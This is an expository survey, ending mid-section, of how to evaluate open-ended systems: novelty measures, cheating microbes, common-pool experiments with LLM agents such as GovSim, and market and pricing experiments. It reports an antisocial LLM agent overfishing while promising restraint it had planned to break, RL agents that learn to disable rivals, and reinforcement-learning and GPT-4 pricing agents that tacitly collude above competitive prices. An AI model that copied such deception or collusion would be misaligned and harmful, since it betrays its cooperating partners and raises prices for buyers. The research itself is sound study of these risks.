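- *Complexity* is the largest number of informative sites in any one genome. A site is informative if the organism's fitness falls when the researcher disables it.
- *Ecology* is the diversity of the population, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share.

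If the first check finds types A and B, the second finds B and C, and the third finds A and C, change is 1 at both the second and third checks. Novelty is 1 at the second check but 0 at the third, because A was already present at the first. Two equally common types give an ecology score of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If one of two types makes up 90% of the population, the score is 0.47 bits.

The complexity measure is rather crude. If two genes can each compensate for the loss of the other, disabling either one has no effect, so the measure counts neither, and a fragile genome can look more complex than a robust one. The measure needs no task, but it does need a way to tell whether an organism has got worse, so it uses fitness, or average reproductive output where the system has no fitness function.

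Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on a simple model in which each genome is a string of 20 bits. Doubling the mutation rate was the only change that reliably sustained novelty until the end of the run, but it greatly reduced complexity because organisms could no longer keep good combinations of bits. Penalising organisms for being too similar raised the ecology score but also reduced complexity. An evaluator therefore has to weight the four measures to say which version is more open-ended.

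The researchers also used Avida, a system of self-copying programs that can earn extra computing time by performing logical operations. When Avida offered no such rewards, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, probably because simpler programs copy themselves faster. In this experiment, at least, complexity kept rising only when Avida rewarded the logical operations, which were tasks the researchers had added to the environment.

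### An observer who is surprised and can learn

Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which a system is open-ended if its products are novel and learnable, deals with noise differently. It imagines an observer who has seen the system's products up to time t and predicts the product of a later time T. The *loss*, ℓ(t, T), is the size of the observer's error. The products are novel if, for every t and every T after it, there is a later T′ with

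E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that less predictable products always lie further ahead. They are learnable if, for any two dates t < t′ before T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the past always helps. An expected error of T − t, for example, would satisfy both conditions.

A television that shows random noise fails this test because, once the observer has learned how often each shade appears, the noise gets no harder to predict. If the television keeps switching to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch surprises the observer, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the new one, so the products are not learnable. Neither result requires a shadow run.

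The definition requires the evaluator to fix an observer and a loss function. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the choice of observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs unpredictable but learns nothing from them. An engineering student is surprised and learns, while an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft understands everything and may find nothing new. The system is open-ended only for the student. A language model can also be the observer. The loss function determines which features of the products matter, so it stands in for what the observer finds interesting. The evaluator has to fix it without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the real products and make up more interesting ones.

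Nobody can watch a system forever, so a practical judgment of whether it is open-ended also needs a time limit. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that trains on a huge range of games in a simulated 3D world. They call it open-ended with a horizon of about one month, because its new abilities surprised observers for about a month of training and then began to level off. Someone who had watched for only two weeks would have seen no sign of this limit.

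### How much information the next reward requires

Zhu and Van Roy's definition replaces the observer with a reward. They call the information needed to earn an average reward of ρ its *bit-equivalent*:

B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I(θ; A) is how much one could learn about θ by seeing A. An agent facing ten slot machines never needs more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, because that is enough to identify one of the ten. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep its average bit-equivalent growing at least in proportion to time.

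An environment can offer unlimited rewards without being open-ended. If a machine pays out any amount the player types in, she can earn as much as she likes without any information, so the bit-equivalent is always zero. Another example is an endless row of slot machines whose average payouts are independent draws from a normal distribution. No machine is the best, so longer searches keep finding better ones. But after trying 1,000 machines, a player needs only about 10 bits to name her favourite, and after trying a million, about 20. The information grows with the logarithm of time, which is far too slow for the environment to count as open-ended.

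An environment can also be open-ended without offering unlimited reward. Zhu and Van Roy's positive example is an endless row of switches, about one in six of which raises the reward. They also consider a version in which the reward is always 0 or 1 and the switches change the probability of getting a 1. The average reward can't exceed 1, but to keep approaching 1 the agent must learn about more and more switches, so the environment is still open-ended.

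Such an environment does not guarantee that an agent will make use of it. An agent that only ever considers the first 50 switches can use at most 50 bits, however long it runs. Thompson sampling, a standard method that guesses a plausible value for each switch and turns on those that look good, fails because it turns on an unlimited number of untested switches, most of which are harmful. An agent succeeds if it starts with a few switches and considers more as it learns.

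This definition gives an evaluator a reason to distinguish an agent that is still learning something useful from one whose score is merely rising. But it requires a reward function and a probability distribution over possible environments, both fixed in advance. It also covers only *bandits*, simple environments in which an action has no effect on later choices and payoffs do not change over time, so it does not apply to a market in which every sale changes what competitors do next. Zhu and Van Roy describe extending it to changing environments as an important next step.

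*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) focuses instead on how an agent produces new solutions. It defines open-endedness as the capacity to search the unlimited set of solutions that can be generated by combining a few basic operations, such as comparing and retrieving. An agent would meet this definition by recombining what it knows in an unfamiliar world, but not by replaying a stored skill. To apply the definition, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a basic operation.

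### Task-free quantities for a single agent

The measures so far mostly describe whole systems. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, asked what one can say about a single agent without using its score. They recorded seven agents playing three Atari games, and five of these in the game Minecraft, for a total of about 2.1 billion steps. The agents included some that trained to score points, some that trained to explore, one that acted at random and one that did nothing. The researchers shrank each screen image to 8 by 8 cells with four levels of brightness, and computed three quantities:

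- *Input entropy* is high if an agent sees many different images about equally often. It uses the same formula as the ecology measure in MODES.
- *Information gain* is how much an agent could have learned about which image follows each action. In practice it rises with the number of different transitions that the agent has experienced.
- *Empowerment* is how strongly an agent's actions influence what it sees next.

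They compared these measures with the game score and with similarity to human play. They defined similarity as the number of images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no agreement.

| | Correlation with similarity to human play | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
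| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Game score | 0.67 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy and information gain therefore tracked human-like play better than the game score did. This is encouraging for evaluating agents without a score, but there are reasons to discount it. An agent that sees more images is more likely to see ones that people saw, so part of the correlation may come from how the researchers defined similarity. The agent that did nothing came last on almost everything, which also tends to raise all the correlations. Even the most human-like agent shared less than 4% of its images with people. Matusch and colleagues also point out that they had few human recordings and did not know what instructions the players had received.

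The random agent also did suspiciously well. In Minecraft, it had the highest input entropy and information gain of any agent, apparently because swinging the camera around produces many different images. Matusch and colleagues suspect that its information gain would fall if the program grouped images by meaning. If so, the agents' ranking depends on how the evaluator represents what the agents see.

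### Novelty outside the chosen dimensions

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham turn this dependence into a general objection in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024). Any measure relies on a model of what the system does, and they argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside that model. The measure may then miss the most important innovations. Suppose a researcher counts new kinds of single-celled organism, and some cells begin to live together as one body. The count might not change, although this is probably the most important event of the run. Dolson and colleagues have no measure for such transitions and invite others to contribute one.

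Hughes and colleagues reply that an outside observer makes measurement possible. This answers part of the objection, since an observer who keeps learning can recognise patterns that nobody listed beforehand. But the loss function stays fixed, so an innovation in a feature it doesn't cover will not register. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer measure that is meant to work for any model. It tracks the repeating cycles into which a system settles, giving more weight to cycles that are longer and that persist for more time, and is zero for a system that stays in one cycle. Someone still has to decide which variables make up the system's state before anyone can tell whether it repeats.

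Stepney and Hickinbotham still use measures in their own work on Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which molecules copy one another and parasites exploit the copying. According to Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures such as evolutionary activity, then designed special ones for the innovations they found. This seems the most workable approach, although a measure designed afterwards for one system cannot easily be used to compare it with another.

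A system can pass general tests without impressing anybody. Dolson and colleagues consider it relatively easy to build a system that falls into the most open-ended class of the activity statistics but does nothing interesting. Taylor disputes the claim that a simple program by Arend Hintze meets every proposed requirement. Dolson and colleagues prefer to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree, and use their measures mainly to see how a single change affects a system.

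### Novelty without benefit

None of these measures shows whether what a system produces is good for anyone. The parasites in Stringmol are innovations, and so are the defences against them. In the fishing model, each greedier type of harvester spreads by selection, so a comparison with a shadow run would identify even the type that destroys the fish as a real adaptation. A forum whose users keep inventing new kinds of fraud could meet Hughes and colleagues' definition if an observer can learn from the old ones. A pond that has supported the same kinds of fish for a century would score close to zero on novelty, even if its owner wants only that stability.

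Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended AI system could create dangerous technology, and that even a harmless one might spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins. They want people to guide such systems towards safe and useful discoveries, which again requires somebody to judge what is useful. They say that directing a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended is an open problem.

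## Experiments on shared resources

A *shared resource* is a stock that many individuals can draw on and that collapses if they take more than regrows. In experiments on shared resources, the researcher measures what each individual gains and, separately, whether the group lasts. These experiments can detect when the harvesters in the fishing model start to take more than the fish can replace, which a novelty measure does not show.

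### Cheating bacteria and yeast

When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, and the rest die or stay as they are. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes *cheaters*, strains that produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with cooperators. Cheaters therefore become more common within the group while reducing the group's spore production.

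In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) took mixtures of cheaters and ordinary cells through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted, but others spread until they caused their own extinction, a case of evolutionary suicide. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, cooperators that were continually exploited in the laboratory evolved into a strain that polices cheaters, probably by releasing something that inhibits them.

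Experiments with yeast show the danger more precisely. Yeast cells growing in table sugar make an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars they prefer. About 99% of these simpler sugars drift away to other cells, so a cheater that lacks the gene for the enzyme can eat them without the burden of making it. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, diluted cultures of these cells 667-fold each day and then let them grow back.

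Cultures of cooperators alone settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre. Mixed cultures of cooperators and cheaters settled at about 57,800, roughly 3% lower, although only 8.6% of their cells were cooperators.

Sanchez and Gore then diluted the cultures 32,000-fold on a single day. All six cultures of pure cooperators recovered, and all six mixed cultures died out. Recovery depends on the density of cooperators, because they supply the sugar, and a mixed culture has only about 5,000 of them per microlitre, a twelfth as many as a pure one. After testing ten strengths of shock, they estimated that cheaters made a population about five times less resilient. An evaluator who only counted cells on an ordinary day would have missed nearly all of this difference in resilience.

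The speed of change also mattered, as it did for Bailey's Ents. One of six mixed cultures survived when the daily dilution rose from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, but all six survived when they first spent ten days at an intermediate level. The cooperators' share of the population is no more reliable a measure than the number of cells, because it rose even as cultures that had become too sparse to recover were dying.

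### Talk and sanctions in human groups

Political theorists have often assumed that agreements about a shared resource are not credible unless an outside authority enforces them. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 2013; first published in 1992) tested this assumption in the laboratory. In some groups, members could talk, either once or repeatedly. In others, they could not talk but could repeatedly penalise each other. In a third set of groups, they talked once and could then impose penalties.

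In the study, subtitled "Self-Governance Is Possible", letting participants talk raised their groups' joint earnings even when nobody could enforce what they had agreed. Penalties without talk helped much less, partly because penalising people is expensive. Groups that combined the two could do very well.

The cost of penalties complicates the scoring. In some experiments, a participant pays a fee to fine someone else. Suppose that one group talks and earns 70 from a pool. Another group uses penalties and earns 80, but its members spend 10 on fees and lose 20 in fines. The second group manages the pool better, but its members take home only 50. If the fines went back to the group instead of to the experimenter, they would take home 70, the same as the first group. The evaluator has to decide whether to score groups by what they earn from the pool or by what their members take home.

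### Four measures of one population

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents learn to collect apples in a small grid world, and each is rewarded only for the apples it collects itself. An apple is more likely to regrow if others are nearby. The chance per time step is 10% with more than four apples nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An agent can also hit another with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps.

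The agents here compete for the same apples, so the sum of their rewards, a natural score for a single agent, doesn't show who got the apples. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track such a system. They report four measures, where Rᵢ is the number of apples that agent i collects, N is the number of agents and T is the length of the game.

- *Efficiency* is the number of apples that the whole group collects per step, ΣRᵢ/T.
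- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ|/(2NΣRᵢ). It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount.
- *Sustainability* is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Early depletion gives a low value.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents in the game, as opposed to in time-out.

Suppose two populations, each with four agents, play for 1,000 steps. In the first, no agent uses the beam. Each agent collects 100 apples at a steady rate, and no apples are left after 400 steps. In the second, one agent guards the best trees with its beam and collects 360 apples, while the other three collect 80 each. The harvest continues steadily to the end, but each of those three agents spends 400 steps in time-out.

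| | Peaceful population | Guarded population |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.65 |
| Sustainability | 200 | 500 |
| Peace | 4 | 2.8 |

The guarded population scores higher on efficiency and sustainability, and the peaceful one on equality and peace. The guarded population has the higher total reward, but three of the four agents collect more apples in the peaceful population, so it would win a vote.

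The sustainability measure also has a weakness, because it depends only on when the agents collected their apples and not on how many are left. A group that waited 900 steps and then stripped every tree would score about 950, far above a group that harvested steadily and left the trees full.

Perolat and colleagues observed a similar conflict between the measures during training. At first the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. After about 900 games they had become so good at harvesting that they emptied the world of apples about halfway through each game. At worst, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about the 1,500th game, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels. This happened because the agents had learned to hit each other with the beam, which left fewer of them free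 to harvest at any time, and not because they had learned restraint. Judged by efficiency alone, the beginning and end of training would look much the same, but peace had fallen steadily since the agents began fighting.

Late in training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that did not, however many others used it. If every agent follows that incentive, all of them use the beam, but the average harvest per agent was highest when seven agents did not. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the other eleven, which were left worse off and exhausted the rest of the map.

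### Language models as fishermen

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave a similar problem to language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100:

stock next month = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

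If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river but keep the same arithmetic.

The agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, from a full lake forever. If they take 60 a month, the stock falls to 80 the next month and 40 the month after, when they catch all the remaining fish. They catch 160 tons in total instead of the 600 they could have had over a year. So even an agent that wants only the largest catch for itself over the year has a reason to show restraint, provided that the others do too.

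Piatti and colleagues mainly measure how many months the resource lasts, but they also report the catch, how equally the agents share it, and *efficiency*, which is the catch as a share of the 600 tons. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs across the three versions. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the smaller models emptied the resource in the first month, before they could talk. When Piatti and colleagues prevented four of the better models from talking, overuse rose by 22%.

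Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. They based it on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" On average, the resource lasted four months longer and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. They interpret this as a benefit of *universalization*, judging an act by what would happen if everyone did it. But the sentence also includes the sustainable limit, which weaker models often fail to calculate, so some of the improvement may come from giving the agents that number.

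Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment three times per model and obtained the same passes and failures. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a separate replication, also reproduced most of the original results. Curvo and colleagues added a version, with arithmetic equivalent to that of the fishing experiment, in which the agents share a house and must remove rubbish before it makes the place unlivable. The table gives averages for some of their models.

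| | Fish: months survived | Fish: efficiency | Fish with added sentence: months | Rubbish: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 59% | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 17% | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 19% | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 23% | 6.7 | 8 |

GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both have perfect scores for survival time, although GPT-4o caught only 59% of the fish it could have. Leaving the rest did not help in this simulation, because a full lake cannot hold any more fish. In a real lake, where the limit is uncertain, the same caution might be wise.

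GPT-4o-mini looks reckless in the fishing version but responsible in the rubbish version, which is a reason not to treat a GovSim score as a fixed trait of a model. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models respond differently when the aim is to avoid a loss. They also mention that the agents began to discuss taking turns, as people do with household chores.

A model's result also depends on its companions, so anyone scoring a model must choose which others to group it with. A single GPT-4o-mini agent placed with four agents running DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, took too much in the first month but accepted a limit after the discussion, and all three groups lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one of three groups lasted the year, and with three, none survived beyond the first month. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average.

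*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's measures into one weighted score that emphasises survival and avoiding overuse. The choice of weights can affect rankings even in the original results. Claude 3 Opus survived the year more often than GPT-4-turbo (47% against 40%) but was less efficient (49% against 52%). On these two measures alone, Opus would rank higher if survival had more than about a third of the weight. Both differences are well within the margin of error, though, so the evidence for either ranking would be weak. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which removes both the discussion and the added sentence, reports survival and total catch separately.

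### Greedy members, laws and exile

By 2026, researchers were testing harder conditions than five similar agents sharing a lake with enough fish. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that groups of agents running Qwen3-32B can sustain the lake without help, but that no group lasted the full 12 months when an agent trained to be antisocial replaced one of the five. In one run, this agent took 30 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each. When they objected, it promised to take 10 next time. It had planned its excuses before the catch, but an evaluator who scored only the conversation would have seen an agreement.

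Piatti and colleagues had already tried a selfish newcomer with GPT-4o, and the share of groups that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent it. A rule that let agents immediately return another agent's catch to the lake by majority vote improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. This penalty has an advantage over a fine because it restores the stock as well as discouraging the offender.

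In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. He used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, and starves and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings fall short. A run succeeds if the group completes 12 rounds and no agent starves. This criterion is stricter than GovSim's, so success rates from the two are not comparable.

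When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of runs succeeded without laws and 75% with them. This difference is suggestive at best, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. In that version, no runs succeeded without laws and 2.5% succeeded with them.

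Each of two changes raised success in the harsh version to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs). One let the agents reason at length before they proposed laws and voted, and the other gave the community a reserve of 100 units that it could distribute by law. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had expelled at least one member, while 10 of the 11 that succeeded with the reserve kept all five. Rehm's success function counts both outcomes as survival because an expelled agent has not starved, but an evaluator who judged individuals would score them differently.

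Agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. When Rehm replayed votes on one such law, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% of the time if the expulsion would take effect only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed no victim. The survival of these groups therefore depends partly on how a choice is presented to them, which a single success rate for a model can conceal.

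Better reasoning has not resolved the conflict between individual and group interests either. *CoopEval* reports that recent models, with or without extended reasoning, consistently act in their own interest in games played only once. Such games are weaker evidence about a fishery, because a single round has no future catch to protect. But *Corrupted by reasoning* reports that in repeated games about contributing to a common fund, reasoning models were the main ones to withhold contributions, stagnate or become unstable. In Rehm's experiment longer reasoning helped, though mostly by making groups more willing to expel someone.

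### A known stock and an agreed collapse

These experiments show that an individual's interests can conflict with its group's, and that researchers can measure the effects on both. The yeast cheater grows faster than its neighbours but leaves the culture less able to survive a shock. The agent that takes 30 tons has the best first month in its group but helps end the fishing for everyone.

The measurements are clear partly because the experimenter built the resource. It is a single stock with a known rate of regrowth and a known level below which it cannot recover, so anyone can calculate that five agents can sustainably take 10 tons each from a full lake. The managers of a real fishery, such as the one for cod off Newfoundland, have to estimate all of this. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that real resources are far more complicated, and suggest adding multiple resources, regrowth rates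 that change, and participants with different interests. With two kinds of fish, one of which eats the other, protecting one stock may mean reducing the other, and the evaluator would again need to weigh them.

GovSim also assumes that everyone regards the loss of the fish as a failure. That is reasonable when five agents have nothing else to live on. But a village might deliberately fish out an invasive species, and a score based on the stock's survival would count that success as a failure. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) points out that research on collective resource use has not settled which benchmark should define a departure from a sustainable outcome.

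A population crash may not be a final failure. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2017) describes engineered bacteria that needed a shared substance to survive a lethal stress. A crash caused by cheaters could help rescue cooperation, because the substance was essential and the population was divided in space. If a crash leaves a few cells in each of many separate pools, pools full of cheaters die out, while a few that happen to contain mostly cooperators can grow back and spread. An evaluator who stopped at the crash would record a failure and miss the recovery. Such a recovery could not occur in GovSim, which allows no more fishing once the stock has fallen below 5 tons.

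## Market experiments and simulated businesses

A sale usually leaves both the buyer and the seller better off, so experimenters can score a whole market by adding up everyone's gains. To make those gains measurable, they assign each buyer a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions* (Posada and López-Paredes, 2008) defines *allocative efficiency* as the total profit that the traders earn divided by the largest total they could have earned.

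Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9. Total profit is highest when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, at 18 − 7 = 11. With the right pairings, all three buyers and all three sellers could trade without anyone losing money, but total profit would fall to 22 − 16 = 6, so efficiency would be 6/11, or about 55%. Efficiency ignores how each pair divides its gain. When the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 2, they gain 8 between them whether the price is 3 or 9. A market can therefore be fully efficient while one side gets nearly all the profit.

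### Random traders in an efficient market

Most of these experiments use a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers can announce prices at any time and accept each other's. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that named prices at random but could not buy above their value or sell below their cost. This restriction was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%.

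In the example above, the restriction stops the buyer at 4 from trading with the sellers at 5 and 9. The buyer at 10 tends to find a partner early because its random bids are higher on average. *The Double Auction Market and Inequality* (Brewer and Ratan, 2017) describes the same process in larger simulated markets. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs trade first, at widely scattered prices. The remaining traders have less to gain, and they trade at prices closer to the *competitive equilibrium*, the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer.

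High efficiency is therefore very weak evidence that anyone in a market trades well. Posada and López-Paredes report that the same random traders earn little when they compete with programs that learn. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman started from markets where no trader could gain by switching to another of a few zero-intelligence rules. A reinforcement learning program that searched a much larger set of strategies still found some that earned more.

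Random traders also don't reproduce everything a competitive market does. Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* shows that random traders' average price can be well away from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50. But random sellers never ask for less than 50 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price is above 50. Efficiency can still be close to 100%, since it doesn't matter which of the identical sellers makes a sale, but buyers pay more than the competitive price.

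How much credit the market deserves is also debatable. Gode and Sunder call the ban on losses "market discipline", but Brewer and Ratan point out that it restricts the traders' choices. Real markets let people overpay. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the original results but finds that they depend crucially on an unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

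### The tournament winner that waited

In March 1990 the Santa Fe Institute began a series of tournaments in which computer programs traded with each other. Economists wrote roughly half of the 30 programs, and computer scientists and mathematicians wrote most of the rest. Miller, Palmer and Rust report that the markets were nearly 100% efficient. Individual programs, however, earned very different profits. In *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994) found that a simple rule of thumb did much better than programs that predicted prices statistically or used sophisticated learning.

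The winning program, by the economist Todd Kaplan, mostly waited. As a buyer, it accepted a seller's price only if the price was no higher than its own value and one of three conditions held: the gap between the best bid and the best offer had become small, the price was at least as good as the best one of the previous period, or time was running out. Economists call such programs *snipers* because they let other traders find a price and then take the deal.

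Brewer and Ratan tested what happens when snipers become common. Their markets had 20 buyers and 20 sellers, each with three units to trade. They began with only random traders and replaced more and more of them with snipers, running 10,000 trading periods for each mixture. The table gives averages for a market in which all traders would earn the same profit at the equilibrium price. A higher Gini coefficient means less equal profits.

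| Share of snipers | Efficiency | Gini coefficient within a period |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 98% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 96% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 76% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.76 |
| 95% | 7% | 0.95 |

Brewer and Ratan (2019) explain in *Profitability, efficiency, and inequality in double auction markets with snipers* that the collapse happens because snipers only accept prices and so can never trade with each other. At 95% snipers, one random buyer and one random seller are left, with three units each, so the market can make at most six trades when it should make about 40.

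This was not visible in the average price, which stayed between 249 and 251 in every mixture, close to the equilibrium price of 250. Individual prices became extremely erratic, but the high and low ones cancelled out.

Snipers also hurt their own profits. While they were rare, they earned at least as much as theory predicts for a competitive market. Once they made up 20% of the traders, they earned less than the random traders, partly because many of them had to accept poor prices at the end of the period. The success of sniping therefore depends on how many traders do it, even though Rust and colleagues called the winning rule robust across a wide range of trading environments.

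Brewer and Ratan's traders could not change strategy. If they could have, sniping might have stopped spreading at between 10% and 20%, where the market still realised at least 96% of the possible gains. Brewer and Ratan also used a purely parasitic version of Kaplan's program, so the last rows of the table describe an extreme case.

Posada and López-Paredes let simulated traders choose between sniping and two strategies that learn. When traders chose based on their own past results, prices always converged to equilibrium, and efficiency was higher than when they imitated successful traders. Part of the reason may be that a trader who copies a successful sniper adds to the crowding that makes sniping unprofitable.

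### How returns depend on invested wealth

Financial markets add a second way for a strategy to spread, because traders who profit from it have more money to invest in it, even if nobody copies them. *Market ecology* treats the wealth invested in a strategy like the population of a species. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer developed the idea in *Market force, ecology and evolution*, which describes financial markets as food webs that show who profits from whom.

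*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors buy the stock when it seems cheap relative to its expected dividends. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. Noise traders trade largely at random, as people do when they need cash or have some to spare.

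The researchers first held the wealth of each strategy constant and measured its average return over many long runs. Broadly, each strategy outperformed the other two when little wealth followed it. The researchers then let each strategy reinvest its profits. On average, wealth moved towards a point where all three earned about 2.05% a year, almost the same as the 2% from holding the stock.

At this point the strategies all have the same average return. Dividing the average return by its variability gives the *Sharpe ratio*, a common measure of a fund's performance. The noise traders have the highest ratio at 0.50, followed by the trend followers at 0.44 and the value investors at 0.31. An investor who chose a fund by its Sharpe ratio would therefore choose the noise traders, who follow the market least closely.

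The strategies also affect the market very differently, which their own returns don't show. In a 200-year simulation, prices swung more when trend followers were rich and less when value investors were. The wealth of the three strategies accounted for 79% of the variation in these swings and 33% of the variation in how far the price strayed from the stock's underlying value. The worst periods came when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers still had plenty.

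Removing trend followers would not necessarily improve the market. Near the point of equal returns, each strategy benefits when either of the others grows, so losing trend followers could also weaken the value investors who steady the price. But when value investors hold 55% of the wealth, trend followers profit at their expense, as predators do from prey.

Chance makes a trader's skill hard to detect even in this simple market. Scholl and colleagues give a rule for how many years it takes to confirm that one strategy has a higher Sharpe ratio than another:

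τ ≈ (s/ΔS)²

Here ΔS is the difference between the yearly ratios, and s is the number of standard deviations the evaluator requires as proof. A broad index of American shares has a ratio of about 0.5. A strategy with a ratio of 0.6 is 20% better, but confirming this at two standard deviations would take (2/0.1)² = 400 years. Even a strategy with twice the index's ratio would take 16 years to confirm. The formula also assumes that the market never changes, so in practice a strategy may stop working before the evaluator has enough data to confirm that it worked.

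### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A firm that tests pricing software will usually look only at its own profit. That profit can rise at customers' expense, as it can when firms secretly agree on prices.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, describes a basic experiment in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each leaves its prices to a simple reinforcement learning program. The programs cannot communicate, but they see the previous period's prices and learn from their own profits. The market's equations give figures for ordinary competition and for two firms that set prices as a single monopolist would.

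| | Competition | Monopoly pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Profit of both firms | 0.446 | 0.675 |
| Benefit to buyers | 0.715 | 0.327 |
| Total | 1.161 | 1.002 |

With monopoly pricing, the firms gain 0.229 and buyers lose 0.388. The total falls because more people buy nothing, 27% of them instead of 6%. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the programs' profit π had moved from the competitive level π_C to the monopoly level π_M:

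Δ = (π − π_C)/(π_M − π_C)

Δ was typically between 70% and 90%. The programs had also learned to defend their high prices. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This is an excellent result if the test is how well a program serves its owner, but a regulator would treat similar conduct by two managers as a cartel if they had agreed on it.

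The result may not apply directly to real shops, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn and each had adapted to one particular rival. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn moved trained programs to new settings with unfamiliar rivals, and the programs consistently failed to sustain the high prices. A pricing program's profit in training is therefore a poor predictor of what it will earn against a rival it has not trained with.

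Language models do not need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave the same kind of pricing problem to agents based on GPT-4. Pairs of agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate. They charged less, though still above the competitive level, when their instructions reminded them that a firm that undercuts its competitor usually sells more.

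### Shopping assistants and the first offer

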